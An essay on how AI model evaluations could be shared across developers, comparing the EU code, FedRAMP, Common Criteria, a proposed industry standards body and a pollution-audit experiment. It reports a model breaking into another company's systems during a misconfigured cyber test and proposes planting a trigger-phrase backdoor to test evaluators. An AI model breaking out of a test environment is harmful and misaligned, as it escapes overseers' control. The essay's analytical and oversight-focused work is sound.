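The EU's code of practice lets companies reuse some conclusions about one model for another. A signatory can skip part of the work on a model with systemic risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code's text, sets out the conditions, which apply separately to each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

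The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The company using the rule must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. A company is presumed to know enough if it built the model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

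The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short, up-to-date benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model riskier. The less it knows about the reference model, the wider the safety margin it must leave.

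A model that meets these conditions for a given risk needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

#### Can a small developer use it?

The rule works best for a company with several models of its own. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it doesn't have to start again for Sonnet. A small company releasing its first powerful model has no similar model of its own to rely on.

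It could hardly use a competitor's closed model either. The full report goes to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial or security details. The competitor would have to share its weights and internal test results voluntarily, and it has little reason to.

An open model is more promising as a reference. The small company can run the same benchmarks on both models and study the reference model's design directly, but developers of open models often don't publish their training data or fully describe their safeguards. Without that information, the company would have to argue that it knows enough and leave a wide margin.

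The most practical reference model is probably an open one from before July 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because it can serve as a reference without having gone through a full assessment. It would suit a company whose model has crossed the EU's computing threshold but is no more capable than the older model. It wouldn't help a company with a model near the frontier. A company that has fine-tuned the reference model would also need to retest the safeguards, since fine-tuning can weaken them even when the training data is harmless.

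Relying on another company's model is also risky because that model can lose its reference status, for example if new evidence shows that it is dangerous. The small company then has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped. The AI Office could make the rule more useful by publishing a list of safe reference models with their benchmark scores and the main facts about their safeguards.

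### Two precedents

#### FedRAMP

The US government has reused security assessments of cloud services since 2011 through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. An assessor examines a service, and one agency authorizes it. Other agencies can read the same assessment instead of commissioning their own, but each still has to decide whether the service meets its needs and issue its own authorization (ITIF, *Reforming FedRAMP*, 2020).

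Agencies have often reused the assessments. According to figures cited in a bill before the U.S. Congress, 239 cloud providers had authorizations by the end of the 2021 fiscal year, and agencies had reused these more than 2,700 times, or about 11 times per provider.

Getting the first authorization has been expensive and slow. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies and providers estimated the cost at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. They calculated it differently because nobody had told them which costs to track, so the programme's savings are hard to estimate. Authorizations took more than a year on average in 2024, according to the GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that the GSA estimated the time had fallen to about five weeks after it introduced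 a more automated process. That estimate probably leaves out much of companies' preparation time.

Another obstacle for small providers was that they traditionally needed a government agency to sponsor their application. The GSA dropped this requirement in a pilot, which, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, opened the programme to several new kinds of service. In 2026 FedRAMP also proposed a temporary route without a sponsor to reduce its backlog, with applications due by December 16, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* (2026). A small AI developer would face the same obstacle if it needed a large customer before it could get its first shared test.

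Two other findings suggest limits to reuse. In a GAO survey covering 2017 to 2019, 15 of 24 agencies said they didn't always use FedRAMP, and one used 90 cloud services that the programme hadn't authorised. A shared assessment can't help if buyers bypass it when it is slow. In the GSA's pilot, none of the companies wanted to reuse assessments they had already passed under other standards, such as the private SOC 2 security audit. Reuse seems to work much better within one set of criteria than between two.

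#### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under a mutual recognition arrangement that began in 1998, about 30 countries accept one another's certificates, so a company doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each country. The national bodies also review one another's work to maintain trust.

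Evaluations at the middle levels of the standard have often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and taken more than a year. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 but didn't receive a certificate for it until October 2002, a year after releasing the next version, Windows XP. An AI developer could release several models in that time. Certificates are normally valid for five years, which would be far too long for an AI model's test results.

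The arrangement publishes statistics on certified products but not on the purchases that rely on them, so there is no figure to compare with FedRAMP's 2,700. Its members at first recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. In 2014 they limited recognition mainly to evaluations against detailed requirements they had written together for a type of product, and otherwise to the two lowest levels. Countries were willing to rely on a foreign laboratory when they had agreed on exactly what it should test.

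For AI, FedRAMP's approach is easier to copy. A group of hospitals could share one evaluation next year while each kept the right to reject the model. Mutual recognition would save small developers more, because a customer in one country would accept a result from another without a new review. But the three government institutes got different maths scores from the same model, so they would have a lot to agree on before accepting each other's results. They could begin with one narrow test, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks, and add others as their results converge.

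### Secrets, leaked questions and wrong results

A full test record may contain information that the developer or the public would want to keep private, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model, details of an unreleased version, or a transcript of a successful attack that others could repeat. The evaluator can publish the score, the settings and a hash of the full record, and show the record itself only to users who sign a confidentiality agreement. Those users can check the record against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it since publication. The public still has to rely on the people who have seen the full record.

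Sharing can also spoil the test, because developers may train on published questions and answers. These can also leak into the test itself. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found leaked data in a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark and removed the scaffold in December 2025. An evaluator can reduce the risk by replacing each question with a code number and publishing only whether the model got it right. Other researchers could still use these results to find out which questions are informative and build shorter tests, but they couldn't re-mark the answers. A few trusted checkers would need to see the originals to do that.

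The developer can also learn the questions when the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. The EU's code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without permission if doing so would undermine the tests. Small developers and their evaluators could put the same term in their contracts.

The hardest problem is liability for a wrong result. If an evaluator misses a serious flaw, the possible damages are limited when one customer relied on its report, but claims from a thousand customers could ruin a small evaluator. The evaluator may earn no more from the shared report than it would have from a single customer.

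Courts have had to decide whether accountants are liable to outsiders who rely on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants who had approved the balance sheet of an insolvent company. New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable to the lender for mere negligence, though they could be for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Other courts have since allowed more claims, and the law differs between countries. Still, a customer who relies on an AI test result found online probably can't count on compensation if the result is wrong.

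Accountants and engineers sometimes solve this by issuing a reliance letter, which gives a named outsider the right to rely on a report, usually up to a fixed sum. An AI evaluator could sell such letters to the bank and the hospital and use the fees to buy insurance. Each letter would list the model's hash, the intended use and the expiry date, and require the evaluator to tell every holder if it found an error. The developer should bear the loss if it gave the evaluator false information or a different model from the one it sells. Customers who want only a rough comparison could use the published score for free, at their own risk.

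## What could go wrong if only one evaluator's verdict counts?

When customers, insurers and regulators all rely on the same evaluator, its delays, mistakes and conflicts of interest affect every model, and a developer that disputes a result has nobody else to ask. But a single evaluator would save a small developer from applying to several, and would stop its competitors from shopping around for a lenient one. The choice became practical in 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body for the most advanced models.

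### The Hassabis proposal

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, which it regulates. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and must approve its rules.

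The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for skill at cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Government laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

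Industry would provide most of the money for the AI watchdog Demis Hassabis proposed, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority on its board and hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Models below the thresholds, such as most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

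The idea was popular with other technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Bloomberg reported within a week that the Trump administration was considering a body of this kind under the SEC. The SEC was an obvious choice because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

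### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government's version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing the body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively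 named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, gives the fullest public account of SAFA's functions. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, set qualifications for independent auditors, and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises. The three companies would presumably pay for it, since Hassabis wanted industry money and the government is no longer involved.

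The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add more tests. The group also had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, who could join, or what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough.

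The list of possible leaders shows how small the field is. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

As of late September, SAFA was still a plan, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Whether it becomes a single evaluator depends mostly on whether it will run tests itself, which is undecided. Many evaluators could work under it if it only writes standards and approves auditors. But if it runs the tests and buyers come to expect its approval, its verdict could become the only one that matters, even if no law requires that approval.

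### A federal agency or an international forum?

Amodei and Altman have each proposed a different kind of body. The table compares their ideas, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes them, with the Hassabis proposal and the plan for SAFA.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Power to stop a release | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | None at first, then a compulsory test for the US market | FINRA |
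| SAFA | Industry body without government oversight | Undecided | FINRA |
| Amodei | Federal agency | Could block a release from the first day | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Altman | International forum led by the United States | Could limit access to frontier models and markets | International Atomic Energy Agency |

Amodei's agency would have the most direct power over a developer, but it would give a small company the clearest way to challenge its decisions. American agencies normally have to publish draft rules, invite comments and defend their decisions in court. A company that failed a private body's test would depend on whatever appeals process that body chose to set up.

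Altman's forum would certify countries as well as companies, so a small developer might lose access to frontier models because its government had not met the forum's standards, even if its own testing was excellent.

SAFA resembles FINRA less than its founders' description suggests. Brokers obey FINRA because federal law requires most of them to join and because the SEC backs its decisions. SAFA would have neither. The companies apparently didn't plan it this way. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), they first wanted federal oversight, and OpenAI's blueprint in June called for a stronger CAISI.

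Some critics would accept an industry body as a starting point. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls Hassabis's offer of a standards body self-serving but describes it as a way for democratic governments to gain some control over AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear plan for making the scheme mandatory.

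### Who objects?

Meta and Nvidia opposed the government's version. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has also questioned the need for new AI rules. In September he called warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Both companies have commercial reasons to resist. Developers would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown, and Meta would have to compete under rules that its rivals had drafted.

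Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would be in charge. He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere's record supports his position, since the company helped write the AILuminate safety benchmark, whose working group anyone could join.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House's secret framework for reviewing frontier models covers only closed models, and that some open-model developers fear customers will switch to models that look "government-approved". SAFA could have the same effect if its first assessments cover only its founders' models. A small company that is exempt from testing saves the cost of the test but has no result to show a bank that asks for one.

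### The case for a single evaluator

A single evaluator could assign scarce specialists where they are most useful, while several evaluators competing for them would bid up salaries without training anyone new. One organisation could pay for a laboratory, a set of secret questions and a human comparison group once, then use them for every model. There would also be fewer places where the questions, or an unreleased model's weights, could leak.

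With a single evaluator, a small developer would apply only once. Suppose the 30-person company from the earlier example has ten customers. If each customer trusted a different evaluator, and each evaluation took two weeks of an employee's time for contracts, secure access and technical questions, the company would spend 20 weeks instead of two. It would also get ten scores instead of one, and they might disagree, as the three government institutes' maths scores did.

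The strongest argument for counting only one evaluator's verdict is that developers couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator. Suppose a model deserves to fail, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can try five evaluators in private and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass rises from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

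Evaluators may also lower their standards to attract business. Some of the best evidence comes from credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Bond issuers usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Adding evaluators can therefore make testing less reliable if the developer both chooses and pays them.

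A single evaluator can give a large developer bad news without losing the developer to a rival. This advantage disappears if testing is voluntary, because a dissatisfied developer can stop having its models tested.

### Longer waits and higher prices

A developer that can't go elsewhere has to wait its turn. If a testing team handles one model at a time, requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives

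> average wait = average length of a review × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the team is busy. If a review takes a week on average, a team that is busy 80% of the time keeps developers waiting four weeks. At 90% the wait is nine weeks, and at 95% it is 19. Nine weeks of salaries for a company with 30 employees would cost about $1 million, assuming $200,000 a year for each.

A large evaluator can work quickly if it has enough staff. Five teams that share one queue and are busy 90% of the time keep developers waiting only about a week and a half, because the next model goes to whichever team is free. But if the evaluator has too few staff, developers can't go elsewhere, and the evaluator decides who goes first. It would have good reasons to start with the most capable models, which usually belong to the largest companies, so small developers could wait much longer than the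 average.

A sole evaluator could also charge high prices. Even companies with a few competitors can make large profits when buyers can't do without the product. Moody's shared most of the ratings market with Standard & Poor's and Fitch, yet more than half its revenue in 2006 was operating profit. A non-profit body such as FINRA has no shareholders to pay, but without competitors it has less pressure to keep its costs down. A flat fee to cover those costs would be hardest on small developers.

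### One mistake repeated for every model

Every evaluator has blind spots. It might use a weak scaffold, set too low a token limit or overlook a type of attack. Suppose 20 models could all help someone make a weapon, and any evaluator has a 10% chance of using a method that misses this ability. If one evaluator tests all 20 with the same method, there is a 10% chance that they all pass.

If evaluators make independent mistakes, having a second one test the same models with a different method cuts the chance of missing the ability in a given model from 10% to 1%. Dividing the models among evaluators doesn't solve the problem. If 20 evaluators test one model each, it is almost impossible for all the models to pass, but there is an 88% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9²⁰), and one may be enough for an attacker.

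The second method has to rely on different assumptions from the first. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Standard & Poor's and Fitch had made much the same mistake because all three relied on similar assumptions about house prices, so investors learned little from checking a second rating.

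In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The outside evaluator, Irregular, had set up the test environment incorrectly, which gave the model internet access. Nolan reports that Irregular described it as the same type of error Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If one evaluator ran every developer's hacking tests from the same template, a single faulty setting could give all of their models internet access.

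A shared mistake is less likely to be discovered when nobody else is testing the same models. Once discovered, it is at least easier to correct, since the evaluator can fix its method and retest everything.

### Dependence on the companies that pay

FINRA collects money from thousands of firms, so losing one would usually do it little harm. If three companies funded SAFA equally and one left, SAFA would lose a third of its income. Its staff would know this even if no company threatened to leave.

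Research on credit ratings suggests that who pays the evaluator affects the verdict. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied a period in the early 1970s when Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. In 1974 it began charging issuers too, and its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

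An evaluator may treat its largest customers most generously. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage securities with similar ratings from large and small issuers. Among securities sold during the 2004 to 2006 boom, those from large issuers later fell further in price, which suggests that the rating agencies had rated them too highly. This doesn't prove that the agencies favoured big customers on purpose, and they faced competition that a single AI evaluator wouldn't. But an AI evaluator with three main funders would depend on each of them far more than a rating agency depended on any one bank.

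FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found that FINRA labelled no brokerages as high-risk in the first year it had the power to, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The missing labels are weaker evidence of favouritism than Bennett's complaint, because high-risk brokerages are often small firms that contribute little to FINRA's budget.

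In AI, the best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions, although Epoch AI said it was keeping some back for independent checks. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

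Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured a score of about 10%. OpenAI's earlier test used a different version of the model, a different selection of problems and probably more computing power, so the gap between the two results isn't evidence of cheating. But outsiders had no way to confirm that OpenAI had kept its promise, and competitors that hadn't paid had never seen the problems.

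### Rules that keep rivals out

SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. A low threshold would subject small developers to the same review as companies with thousands of employees, while a high one would exempt them but leave them without the "frontier" label, which Hassabis told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset". Either threshold could give the founders an advantage over small developers, even if the founders chose it honestly.

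The founders also know the certification process best, because they are designing it. Axios points out that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". Critics call the likely result regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public protect the regulated companies instead.

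Some requirements could shut out open models without mentioning them. If the standard demanded that a developer be able to withdraw a dangerous model or monitor every user, no one could publish weights and still comply. There are good safety reasons for wanting both abilities, so it would be hard to tell whether the standard's drafters wanted to stop attackers or competitors. Antitrust law offers some protection against standards written to exclude rivals, but a small company could easily run out of money before a lawsuit ended.

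The power to coordinate a slowdown is especially sensitive because it could prevent a disaster, but a well-timed pause would also preserve the leading companies' advantage. Hassabis's proposal reduces these dangers with an independent majority on the board and seats for open-source representatives. The reports on SAFA don't show whether the companies will keep either safeguard.

### Political pressure

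A government can influence many test results more easily if they all come from one organisation. American politics has already disrupted CAISI's leadership. The Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the centre, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months without giving a reason, according to Kahn.

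A government that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated could push an evaluator to pass models quickly. Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes". A government could also delay a company it dislikes. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Security concerns may have justified the order, but a small developer might not have survived a similar interruption.

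The government has less direct control over a private evaluator, but officials can still put pressure on it through its funders, who need export approvals, government contracts and friendly regulators. Foreign evaluators are vulnerable too. The UK's AI Security Institute temporarily lost access to new models at the White House's request. An official evaluator with clear legal powers and a director who is hard to dismiss might be better protected than a voluntary industry body.

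### Models tuned to one test

Developers are most tempted to train for a test when one score decides whether customers buy their model. Chatbot Arena illustrates the risk. Users of the website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and a formula turns the votes into a ranking. By early 2025, this ranking was one of the most closely watched in the industry.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model before choosing which to publish. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

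The study also estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open models shared 29.7%, or less than 0.4% each on average. More data gives a developer more chances to learn what voters ask and which answers they like. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture rich in Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve.

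The site's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and that its simulation of private testing was flawed. They said that any developer could submit models and that the site published scores only for versions the developer released to the public. They also argued that votes collected after release would correct a lucky score.

New votes can remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of what a developer has learned about voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators then tightened their rules. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited, so they had an interest in the result. However, Meta's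 two rankings are public and don't depend on the study's estimates.

Hassabis has proposed two defences: updating the tests perhaps every three months and eventually writing some of them without the developers' help. Until then, the body would consult the leading companies as it developed its tests, so their staff would know what the tests measure months before a small developer saw its first result.

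## How can common criteria be kept without relying on one evaluator?

Developers and customers can share criteria without sharing an evaluator. One group writes the criteria, several accredited evaluators test models against them, and a separate body checks the evaluators' work. A small developer still needs only one test that all its customers will accept, and one evaluator's mistake doesn't affect every model.

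Evaluators may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did. The checking body therefore has to control which evaluator tests each model and how that evaluator is paid. The best evidence that this can work comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed specific science degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its approval for a false report.

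According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, less than the measurements alone cost at most plants. Some auditors were apparently selling reports without taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. For two years, these plants had audits under a new system:

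- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

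Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within limits.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. The difference therefore came from their incentives rather than their competence, so stricter entry requirements would probably not have helped much.

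About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on false reports, because a few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

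Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If no one re-checked their work, auditors could easily take the higher pay without improving their audits, and re-checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. They tentatively estimate that the new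 system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

An evaluator chosen by the developer has the same conflict of interest, because it knows the developer can go elsewhere next time. Price also matters here. If running a test costs $9,500 and an evaluator offers it for $5,000, the customer should ask which parts of the test the evaluator plans to leave out.

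Re-checks are easier for open-weight models than for factories. Pollution changes from day to day, so the engineers had to visit soon after the auditor. A published weights file doesn't change, and a checker can download it months later and repeat the test without telling the developer. With a closed model, the developer may notice the re-test and could supply a different version.

However, Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor was wrong. AI evaluators can disagree honestly, as the three government institutes did when they measured one model's maths skills. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. An accuracy bonus for such tests would reward evaluators for guessing what the checker will say. The bonus makes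 sense only where a checker can repeat the test exactly and a program can mark it.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but only a few teams can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would willingly pay into one.

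### What the design would cost a small developer

Suppose the 30-person company from the earlier example needs an evaluation that costs $9,500, about the price of one PaperBench run. The table gives rough costs for the rest of the system. The assumptions are illustrative, because no such system exists for AI.

| Part of the system | Added cost per evaluation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | $2,000 | Approval costs an evaluator $50,000 a year, spread over 25 evaluations |
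| Assignment | A few days of staff time | The company has to give an unfamiliar evaluator access |
| Central payment | $475 | The fund charges 5% for administration |
| Spot re-tests | $1,900 | The fund repeats one evaluation in five and spreads the cost |
| Appeal | Nothing, or up to $19,000 | The company pays for two re-tests if it loses |
| Withdrawal of approval | $190 | One evaluation in 50 becomes invalid, and the fund pays for a new one |

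Without an appeal, the company would pay about $14,100 instead of $9,500. The higher price is 2.8% of a $500,000 project budget, so the company could afford one evaluation but not one for every trial version of a model.

Accreditation should check evaluators' qualifications and test whether they can find flaws. The accrediting body could give each applicant a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to reveal passwords when it sees a certain phrase, and approve only those that find it. Accreditation also has to be cheap. If it cost $50,000, an evaluator that does five evaluations a year would have to charge $10,000 extra for each to recover the cost within a year. Small evaluators would then leave the market, and the system could end up with a single evaluator. Accrediting evaluators separately for each field would let a small team of hackers qualify for cybersecurity without hiring virologists.

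Each company can be assigned an evaluator at random from those qualified and available. The company should be able to reject one for a good reason, such as a financial link to a competitor. This gives it little power to seek out a lenient evaluator. If one of five evaluators is lenient, a company that rejects a strict one raises its chance of getting the lenient one from 20% to 25%. If it could choose freely, it would get the lenient one every time.

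The central fund should pay for computing costs separately from the evaluator's work. If it paid one flat fee for both, an evaluator could increase its profit by giving the model fewer tokens, which can hide dangerous abilities. The fund could also charge small companies less, as some regulators do.

The share of evaluations that should be re-tested depends on how many each evaluator does. An audit team in Gujarat could handle up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, and each had a 20% chance of a re-check that would expose it, the team would have about a 96% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that falsified five reports a year would have only a 67% chance. Re-testing half of its evaluations would raise this to 97%, but would add $4,750 to the company's bill instead of $1,900. Repeating a random part of each evaluation would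 cost less.

**Appeals** protect a company from an evaluator's mistake, but they also give a bad model another chance to pass. Suppose each evaluator reaches the wrong verdict 20% of the time, independently of the others. If passing one re-test overturns a failure, a model that deserves to fail passes 36% of the time. If the company has to pass two re-tests, this falls to 23%, and a model that deserves to pass fails only 7% of the time. The fund should refund the cost of successful appeals, but a small company might still be unable to risk $19,000, so it should first have the option of a cheaper review of the test record for obvious errors.

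**Withdrawing an evaluator's approval** can hurt developers that did nothing wrong. Under Gujarat's rules, the regulator could cancel a dishonest auditor's reports on all the other plants it had audited. An AI company whose evaluation was cancelled this way would lose a result its customers rely on. It should have a few months to get a new evaluation, at the fund's expense, unless there are signs that its model is dangerous.

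### How much does a second evaluator add?

Suppose each of two evaluators misses a certain dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But evaluators often make similar mistakes, because they use the same tasks, software or assumptions. The correlation between their misses, r, measures this. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both always miss the same flaws. If each evaluator misses a flaw with probability p,

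> chance that both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the chance that both evaluators miss the flaw is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%. The second evaluator reduces the chance of missing the flaw by only 10.5 percentage points, half as much as an independent one would for the same fee. If the first evaluator misses the flaw, the second has a 65% chance of missing it too.

This makes it expensive to give every model a second evaluation. If one model in 20 has such a flaw and each extra evaluation costs $9,500, finding one more flawed model costs about $900,000 when the evaluators are independent and $1.8 million when the correlation is 0.5. That could be worth paying to prevent a biological attack, but not to find a chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice. Most small developers should need a second evaluator only if a cheap first test suggests that their model is unusually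 dangerous.

Adding a second evaluator also increases false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly fails 10% of sound models, their errors are independent, and either can block a release, together they fail 19% of sound models. A disagreement should therefore lead to a closer look at both records before anyone blocks the release.

### Keeping results comparable without repeating the same mistakes

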